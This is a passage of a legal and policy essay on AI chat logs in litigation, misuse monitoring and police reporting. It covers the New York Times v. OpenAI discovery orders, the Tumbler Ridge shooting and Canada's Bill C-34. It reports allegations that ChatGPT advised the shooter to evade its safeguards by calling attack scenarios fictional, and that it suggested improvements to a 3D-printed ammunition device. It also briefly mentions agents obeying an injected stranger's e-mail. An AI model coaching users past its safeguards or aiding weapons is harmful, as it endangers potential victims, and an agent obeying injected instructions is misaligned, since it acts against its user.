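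Danger to life needs its own exception, because some of the most urgent conversations, such as those in which a user is planning suicide, involve no crime. Robbins would allow narrow emergency disclosures under a judge's supervision. A judge's prior approval could take too long, so the law might let a provider warn someone first and justify the disclosure to a judge afterwards. Lawmakers would have to decide whether prosecutors could use the disclosed chats at trial. People might stop confiding dangerous thoughts if prosecutors could use them, but without that evidence the police might prevent an attack and be unable to prove who had planned it.

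Neither exception would give incident investigators the logs they need to find out how many agents obeyed the stranger's e-mail, because the victims had committed no crime and their lives were not in danger. Each victim could waive the privilege, but investigators would first have to identify and contact them all. A narrower privilege would avoid this problem by protecting conversations in which a user seeks advice but not records of what an agent did. Nora's questions about her legal position would stay private, but investigators could still see the log entry showing that her agent had forwarded the contract. The model's reasoning would be harder to classify, because the same few lines might refer to both her questions and the agent's actions.

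## The New York Times case: court orders to keep and hand over chats

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted a sample of all users' chats, whereas in the privilege cases one side wanted the chats of a specific person. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that they had trained their models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced its journalism. A federal court in Manhattan is now hearing the suit together with others by news organisations and authors.

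The plaintiffs need ChatGPT's past answers to show how often it repeats their work. They won one order that made OpenAI keep chats it would have deleted, and others that made it hand over millions of chats it had kept anyway. Some press accounts treat these two sets of chats as one.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the news publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI resisted a "preserve everything" request, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would set the data aside without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that a significant volume of chats had been deleted.

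On 13 May 2025, Wang therefore ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" in its objection of 3 June (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025).

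According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with such an agreement. If Nora had deleted a chat about her cardiologist from a personal ChatGPT account that summer, it would have disappeared from her screen but stayed on OpenAI's servers. A colleague with an Enterprise account could still have had a similar chat erased.

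The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains listed by the publishers, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

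OpenAI says the remaining archive contains data from April to September 2025. It says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the archive, and only to meet legal obligations. As of October 2025, OpenAI did not plan to give the archive to the Times or the court.

### Whether the order was a seizure

In *The Surveillance State*, Warren (2025) argues that the preservation order was itself a Fourth Amendment seizure because the court, as part of the government, took control of millions of people's conversations when it stopped OpenAI from deleting them. A seizure must be reasonable and particular, and he argues that this order was neither because it required OpenAI to keep everything from everyone. He also fears that the government could create an archive through a civil case and later subpoena it as ordinary business records.

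Wang had answered a similar complaint by noting that the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency. This answer is only partial, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the whole government, not just the police.

A better answer is that anyone in a lawsuit already has to keep relevant evidence. If an order enforcing that duty counted as seizing the words of every outsider in the evidence, a judge could hardly tell a company to stop deleting its e-mail without first satisfying the Fourth Amendment for everyone who had written to it. The users' claim to possession is also uncertain, since OpenAI held the chats before and after the order. Even if the order was a seizure, a court might find it reasonable, because OpenAI locked the data away and the publishers did not get to read it.

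*Chatrie*, decided nine months after Warren wrote, helps his side a little. Justice Gorsuch, writing only for himself, treated Location History as Chatrie's property partly because Chatrie could delete it, and the preservation order took away ChatGPT users' power to delete their chats.

Warren's fear of a later subpoena is easier to defend than his claim about seizure. If a user deleted a chat and the provider kept it only because a judge ordered it to, the user did not in any ordinary sense accept the risk that the third-party doctrine depends on. A court could therefore require a warrant before the police read the saved chats, even if it saw nothing wrong with the order to keep them.

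### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

The publishers had first asked for logs "related to" their content in May 2024. OpenAI answered that it could not easily search for them. It compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details, such as the creation date, remain searchable. It would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentioned The New York Times. The two sides agreed to decompress a sample instead and draw statistical conclusions from it.

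The publishers and OpenAI then argued about the size of the sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million in June. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million. They eventually accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business and API customers.

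The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant to their works, or between 200 and 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million because it would hold six times as many relevant conversations. At those rates, OpenAI would hand over at least 16,000 other chats for each relevant one in the smaller sample.

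In October 2025 OpenAI refused to hand over the whole sample. It offered to look for relevant chats using search terms and n-gram matching, which finds runs of words that a chat shares with an article. For the other chats, it would provide only classifier labels, showing for instance how many were about news. The publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats.

Wang granted their request on 7 November 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why it would not be enough to remove identifying details from the chats and rely on the protective order, which limits how the parties may use and share evidence. She also pointed to a copyright suit by music publishers in which Anthropic had to produce a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy against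 a forced handover.

On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere" but found all 20 million chats relevant. Chats that copied the publishers' articles related to the publishers' claims, and the rest related to OpenAI's fair use defence, because OpenAI argued that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to journalism. Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. She counted the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as a third safeguard. The next day she extended the order to the authors who were suing OpenAI.

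### Wiretapped callers and ChatGPT users

OpenAI appealed to Judge Stein, relying mainly on *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010). There, a trial judge had ordered defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thousands of wiretapped phone calls, including conversations of hundreds of innocent people. The Second Circuit held that the judge should have limited the order to relevant calls. It added that a protective order was not enough, because the SEC would still receive the calls.

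Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he considered the wiretaps a much greater invasion of privacy, because the callers did not know they were being recorded and the recording may have been illegal. Nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep its logs, and its users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" (quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Stein also found no legal authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial).

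Because of this difference, a wiretapped caller has a stronger grievance than a ChatGPT user, but the user's grievance isn't necessarily weak. Users gave their words to OpenAI, but few would have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The Second Circuit's concern about irrelevant and highly personal conversations applies to typed conversations too. Stein's reasoning also resembles that of *Miller*, the bank records case. *Chatrie* narrowed *Miller* six months after Stein ruled, but it limits police searches and does not govern civil discovery. In *Heppner*, Rakoff had already cited a January order from this litigation.

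As a district judge, Stein could overturn Wang's ruling only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so he was not deciding the question afresh. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. Another magistrate judge could balance them differently and also be upheld.

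OpenAI might have had a stronger objection under the SCA, which has no exception for civil discovery. Its brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025), cites the federal discovery rules but no statute. By the time OpenAI invoked the SCA in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, it had already lost the dispute over the 20 million chats.

### What de-identification removes

De-identification means removing the details that link a record to a person. OpenAI prepared the sample in several steps:

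- The publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list that gave information about each chat but not its text.
- OpenAI retrieved those conversations from offline storage and unpacked them.
- It ran the text through its own software to remove names, contact information and numeric identifiers.
- It then had to give the cleaned text to the plaintiffs and their experts under the protective order.

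The third step is easy in a customer database, where names and telephone numbers have their own columns. In a chat, they can appear anywhere, and a person can also be identifiable from other facts.

Suppose Nora types: "Write to Priya Shah at priya@example.com. I'm giving the opening talk at the dental equipment fair in Toronto, but I have to be home by Friday for my cardiologist." The software would remove Priya's name and email address but leave the details about Nora. Anyone who looked up the opening speaker in the fair's programme would then know that Nora sees a cardiologist.

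OpenAI conceded this limit, telling Stein in two sworn statements that its process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code. It cited an example from August 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one user from what she had searched for. The reporters had only search queries to work from, while a chat can contain whole paragraphs about someone's life. A language model that can search the web could also try to match many chats to public records, which would take reporters far longer.

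Stricter software can redact too much. On 15 January 2026, ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions to the sample "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). A month earlier, OpenAI had argued that de-identification removed too little. Both complaints could be right, because software that looks for names and numbers can delete a harmless reference to a public figure and leave Nora's opening talk in place.

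Agent logs would be harder to strip of identifying details than these chats, which all date from 2024 or earlier. A log of Nora's week would contain other people's e-mails, and the order and timing of her agent's steps could identify her even without any text. Her flight, for example, would narrow the search to the passengers on one plane.

### The publishers' need and the absent users

The publishers had good reason not to accept OpenAI's searches, because the defendant would have chosen the matches and they could not have checked what it missed. A search for matching phrases might overlook an answer that paraphrased an article closely enough to replace it. The publishers also could not fairly contest OpenAI's account of how people use ChatGPT if they saw only OpenAI's own labels.

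But the people who wrote the chats had no lawyer in the case and no opportunity to object. When the plaintiffs in *Assini v Hayward* subpoenaed John Recchio's chats, he could argue against it, and he won. ChatGPT users whose chats were in the sample probably never found out. The Times had kept its own staff's AI chats from OpenAI, partly by claiming that they would reveal confidential reporting. OpenAI asked why equally private details in its users' chats deserved less protection. But it was an imperfect advocate for those users, because withholding their chats also protected it from damaging evidence.

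Notifying the sampled users and letting them opt out would have respected their wishes, but the sample would no longer have been random. A better compromise might have been to keep all 20 million chats on a secure computer, let the publishers' experts run their own searches there, and allow them to read only the matches and a much smaller random selection. The publishers could then have tested OpenAI's claims without receiving millions of irrelevant conversations, though they could not have browsed the rest for patterns they had not thought to search for.

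### The logs since January 2026

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. She told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify them, in an instruction quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that these 88 million conversations had only recently come to light. They date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the sets do not overlap, OpenAI has now had to produce 108 million chats in total, nearly the 120 million it had resisted.

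ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it destroyed evidence and misled them for two years about its ability to search its logs and training data. According to a Ukrainian article, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified in April that the company had collected about 78 million anonymised chats before the Times sued, and had used them internally to measure how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. The article also reports that the publishers accuse OpenAI of replacing millions of the chats they had chosen for the sample.

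If the publishers describe the testimony accurately, OpenAI's complaint about the burden of preparing chats was much weaker than it seemed in 2025, though the users' interest in privacy would be the same. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the start of November the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial.

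### Logs kept for safety

Wang and Stein asked whether the chats were relevant and whether the safeguards were adequate. Neither judge's reasoning depended on why OpenAI had kept the chats. A civil litigant can therefore seek a log that a provider keeps only to detect misuse, along with the classifier's output. The plaintiffs in this case had obtained classifier data about ChatGPT's behaviour before the dispute over the full sample.

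If hundreds of victims of the stranger's e-mail sued Nora's provider for failing to stop the attack, they would have good reason to demand every session that the safety check flagged that week, including Nora's. Even if she had deleted her session, a provider with a rule like Anthropic's might still have the text a year later, only because the check had flagged it.

The provider could not solve the problem by deleting the sessions after the attack, because it would have to preserve relevant evidence once it expected a lawsuit. Preserving them might not help its safety staff either. OpenAI says it may use the chats it still holds from 2025 only to meet legal obligations, so staff could not search them for misuse.

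## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: misuse monitoring and reports to police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for misuse connected with violence after a staff review, but it did not tell the police. The complaint in this case is that OpenAI knew about alarming chats and did not report them, whereas the investigators in Maine and the publishers in New York had to demand chats from the company.

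### What OpenAI knew

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some thought the chats pointed to real danger, but management decided not to report them.

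She then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting users who return after a ban missed. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public (O'Leary, 2026). The company then gave the account to the police.

The shooting began at Van Rootselaar's home, where she killed her mother and younger brother. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The Standard reports that 27 people were injured. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

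The magazine Mother Jones published two articles about some of the chats in the autumn, according to The Canadian Press. One reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The other, which relied on several unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and had suggested improvements. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT told her as well as for not alerting the police.

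### The threshold for a report, then and now

O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police. In a statement quoted by The Standard, the company described the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Under the second wording, which uses "or" instead of "and", a credible plan would have been enough even if it was not imminent.

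The policy OpenAI published two months after the ban is closer to the stricter version. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not refer cases of self-harm, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

OpenAI's current threshold for reporting to police is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). The wording has changed little, but staff now apply it more flexibly. OpenAI can treat a risk as imminent even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

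OpenAI already knew what Van Rootselaar had done when it gave that assurance, which makes the assurance less convincing. A better test would be to count how many harmless users OpenAI would also report to the police under the new criteria.

It is also unclear when OpenAI changed the criteria. O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 says the company began working with experts on them "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, including the shooter's. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, later said the company would recheck old cases under them, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

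A provider can recheck old cases only if it still has the chats. If OpenAI had erased flagged conversations after 30 days, it could not have reread in February the ones its staff had read in June. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years, which would leave enough time for a recheck like this.

### How misuse monitoring works

OpenAI's monitoring starts with software that examines what users write and how they behave. The software includes classifiers, which score text for signs of a forbidden purpose, and reasoning models, which can analyze a conversation at more length. It also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones.

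Trained reviewers then assess the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a closer look. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

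Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk of real-world harm, and this can lead to a report to the police. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent, but it shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe.

Anthropic keeps flagged chats longer, which implies that its monitoring also starts with automated systems that detect breaches of its usage policy. OpenAI says that some misuse involving violence is visible only across many messages, and Anthropic said the same about sophisticated misuse when it defended its 30-day retention rule.

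Nora's session on Wednesday shows why reviewers need context. A reviewer who saw only the outgoing e-mail with the sales contract would think Nora was stealing from her company, but one who also read the stranger's message that arrived just before it would see her as the victim. The fuller review is fairer to Nora, but it also lets someone she doesn't know read part of her mailbox.

Links between accounts matter most when misuse is organised. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. One was a crime group, reportedly based in Cambodia, that was trying to use AI to work more efficiently. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, to romance scammers and to a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister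 (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, The Star, 2026). Some of the fraudsters had posed as law firms or US officials.

Networks like these leave traces across many accounts, but one person planning an attack may leave only a few conversations. The number of networks is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI finds people like Van Rootselaar. OpenAI also connected her second account to her first only once it had her name, which shows the limits of matching accounts.

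### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

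Even without a breakdown, the number is large compared with the 174 content and emergency requests that OpenAI received from governments in the first half of 2026. The periods differ, and OpenAI does not say how much of a user's chat a typical referral contains. Still, the police now appear to learn about dangerous chats more often from OpenAI's reports than from their own requests. Requiring a warrant before the police can demand chats would not affect those reports.

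OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cited two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

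His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. If so, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT was playing along with a story, urging him on or trying to calm him. Sending the whole conversation would disclose more of a user's private life to the police, but would give an innocent user a better chance of being understood.

### What US law allows a provider to volunteer

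The SCA permits a covered provider to report a dangerous chat but does not require it to. Its emergency exception applies only if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". Because the standard is good faith, a provider that makes an honest mistake is protected. The exception covers only communications related to the emergency, so one threatening message would not justify handing over a user's whole history.

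The exception fits an imminent attack much better than a vague threat. If a user describes violent fantasies for days but names no date or place, staff may be worried without believing that the police need the chats immediately. OpenAI's requirement of an imminent risk roughly matches the Act's standard. A provider that wanted to report less urgent cases would need another exception, unless the Act did not cover that provider.

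One other exception covers evidence of crime, but only if the provider came across it inadvertently. A company that scans chats for such evidence could hardly rely on this exception.

The Act's exception would have let OpenAI's managers make a report in June 2025 if they had agreed with the employees who saw real danger and had thought the danger urgent.

The Act also complicates reporting to Canadian police, because it defines a "governmental entity" as an American federal, state or local body. On that wording, the emergency exception does not cover sending chats directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A company could send them to the FBI instead, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case. The Act restricts disclosure of non-content records only when the recipient is an American government body, so the company could give a user's name and sign-in times to the RCMP directly. O'Leary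 promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. If the Act covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI failed to show in the December order, the company could use those contacts more easily to share names than chats.

A provider's voluntary scanning is a private search. A law requiring providers to scan might change that, and courts have already faced this question in cases about child-abuse material.

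### Why most flags are false

Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1 billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning to kill someone. Its software detects 99 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

The software would flag 990 planners and about 1 million harmless people, including novelists, history students, people joking about their boss and people frightened of somebody else. If the provider sent every flag to the police, officers would have to investigate about 1,000 people for each planner they found.

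Now suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation, recognise 90 per cent of the real planners and wrongly report 1 per cent of the harmless users.

| Stage | Real planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 891 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 12 |

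The review keeps about 990,000 people from being reported to the police, but it also misses 99 planners whom the software had found. At ten minutes per conversation, it would take about 100 people working full time for a year. For at least half of the reports to be right, the reviewers could wrongly pass on no more than about one in 1,100 harmless users, so a provider might add a third stage with specialists.

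OpenAI's handling of Van Rootselaar's first account resembles the loss in the last row. The software flagged the account and people reviewed it, but they did not report it to police. A better classifier would not have changed that decision, though better matching of accounts might have caught her when she opened a second one.

If the provider in the example lowered the software's threshold so that it caught 99.9 per cent of planners but flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would find nine more planners and flag 9 million more harmless people. Lowering the reviewers' threshold would add far fewer false reports, because reviewers see only the users the software has already flagged.

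But human review also reduces privacy, since a stranger would read the chats of a million harmless people in the example. Two ChatGPT users object to this kind of reading in the proposed class action over outside reviewers, which they filed in September 2026. According to Law360, they also accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are. If providers responded to such suits by cutting human review, they would have to rely more on software, and would either report more innocent people or miss more dangerous ones. Providers could reduce the conflict by telling users plainly who reads flagged chats and by keeping safety review separate from other uses.

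The example assumes that people planning attacks reveal their plans to the chatbot. Someone who never mentions an attack, or presents it as the plot of a novel, may not be among the 990. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to call her scenarios fictional. Doing so would have made her look more like the harmless users reviewers are supposed to let go.

### Canada's Bill C-34

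Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said afterwards that if changes did not come "very quickly, the government's going to be making changes" (The Logic). Experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution about a new reporting law.

On 10 June the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and place duties on the operators of social media and chatbots. It covers chatbots that are open to the public and can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. This would probably include ChatGPT but not an agent that only a company's own employees can use.

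The bill would require chatbot operators to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group campaigning against the bill, describes the details in the Epoch Times. Under section 51, if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or to cause someone's death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and refer it to a suitable crisis service. Under section 58, the operator would have to tell the commission what criteria and processes it has, if any, for passing dangerous cases to the RCMP.

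By this account, section 58 requires a company to disclose its reporting policy but does not require it to report. A company with no such policy could apparently comply by saying so. If the bill had been law in June 2025, the commission would have known OpenAI's threshold for reporting, but section 58 would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar.

British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but considered it weaker than the province had wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, makes the related criticism that proposals to restrict access to chatbots do not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

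The bill has not passed. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the attention has gone to a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, and much of the rest to the definition of hate speech.

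### Arguments over more reporting

Officials who want more reporting argue that companies cannot be left to set their own rules. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before the committee. The June 2025 decision supports this argument, because the company had its own interests to consider when it weighed a user's privacy against the public's safety, and nobody outside could review its choice. A ban without a report may also be the worst available outcome. The user learns that the company has noticed, and the company can no longer monitor the account, but nobody who could visit the user or remove a weapon is alerted.

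Neilson fears that the bill will make companies overcorrect. He expects them to monitor more, keep more and send doubtful cases to the police to avoid penalties, which could reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. People might then stop asking chatbots about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. The police could also receive conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

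His claim that section 51 would force companies to monitor everything is open to doubt. The bill has a section headed "Proactive search of content not required". A chatbot also has to process each message to answer it, so it could stop a threatening conversation and show the user a crisis line without anyone storing or reading the chat. The danger he describes comes more from the penalties, because a company that fears a large fine for missing one attacker and expects no penalty for reporting a harmless user will tend to report.

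The base rates make that imbalance serious. A wrongful report can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or lead to weeks in custody, as happened to the Brazilian farmer. A law could correct the imbalance by requiring companies to publish how many of their reports proved unfounded, and by protecting reasonable decisions not to report as well as reasonable reports.

CIPPIC says Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed another proposal, in which Canadian experts outside the company would assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. These experts would have no commercial interest in the decision. But if the government appointed them, sending them a chat might amount to giving it to the state before anyone had decided that the user was dangerous.

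OpenAI has also announced changes that do not depend on reports. Rijo writes that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and less practical information about weapons to teenagers, and will be able to end a chat if the user keeps fixating on hurting someone. These measures withhold some information from users but disclose nothing about them to the police.

### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

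In the United States, plaintiffs are asking courts to recognise a duty to warn under existing law. By July 2026, families affected by the shooting had already sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia was preparing its own case (Digital Journal, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026). The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts eight claims, all under California law, and notes that no court has applied the duty at the centre of the case to an AI company. The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered promised safety reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

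People in the United States generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arises from the therapist's special relationship with the patient. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

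The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI was in a similar position to a therapist, because it knew about a user's violent thoughts, employed people to assess them, and judged them serious enough for a ban. OpenAI could answer that it offers software to hundreds of millions of people and treats none of them as patients. If the June 2025 chats named no victim, the plaintiffs would also struggle even if the rule for therapists applied.

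Altman's call for an AI privilege makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. If the law gave chats the confidentiality of therapy, a court or legislature could reasonably impose the therapist's duty to warn as well.

OpenAI is also contesting such a duty in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That defence may be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had discussed whether to call the police.

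A ruling for the plaintiffs would encourage every provider to report more, but it might also encourage them to monitor less. If liability depends on what a company knew, a company could reduce its liability by never reviewing its users' chats. A court could avoid creating that incentive by asking what a reasonable provider would have found, but that would come close to requiring all providers to monitor.

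### Why the judge unsealed the chats

The chats are about to become public under Judge Corley's order of 3 December. OpenAI had opposed disclosure, citing the RCMP's continuing investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as well as the SCA. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. She called the reference to privacy law "vague". The requests had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

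She also found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported many of the messages. She refused the plaintiffs' own request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged answers to requests for violent sexual fantasies. The public could not judge that issue without reading the answers.

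Most users' chats would raise different considerations. Van Rootselaar is dead, the press had published much of what she wrote, and the plaintiffs say the chats help explain a mass killing. If the victims of the attack on Nora's agent sued her provider and filed her flagged session as an exhibit, Nora could appear in court and ask the judge to redact references to her cardiologist and her employer's contract, but only if someone told her that the session had been filed.

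Corley ordered the release for 8 December with one exception. She held back conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for keeping them sealed.

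## Child-abuse reports: when a provider's scanning counts as a government search

US law generally lets a provider decide whether to report a user who seems dangerous. The main exception is the sexual exploitation of children. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, obliges a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence to report it as soon as reasonably possible. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that Congress established, and NCMEC passes it to the police. The duty covers sexual images and videos of children and, since 2024, child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.

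A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. A provider that does report must preserve what it reported for a year, along with any reasonably accessible files that give context, even if the user has deleted the chat.

But subsection (f) does not require providers to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences, so a company that never scans may have nothing to report. Most of the prosecutions that start with these reports depend on the scanning being voluntary, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that scans by choice.

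### Reports from AI companies

AI companies now send NCMEC far more reports than they did two years ago. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives 75,027 for the first half of 2025 and 947 for the first half of 2024. These totals are higher than the number of users involved because OpenAI may file several reports about one person or image and counts follow-up reports. The company reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads.

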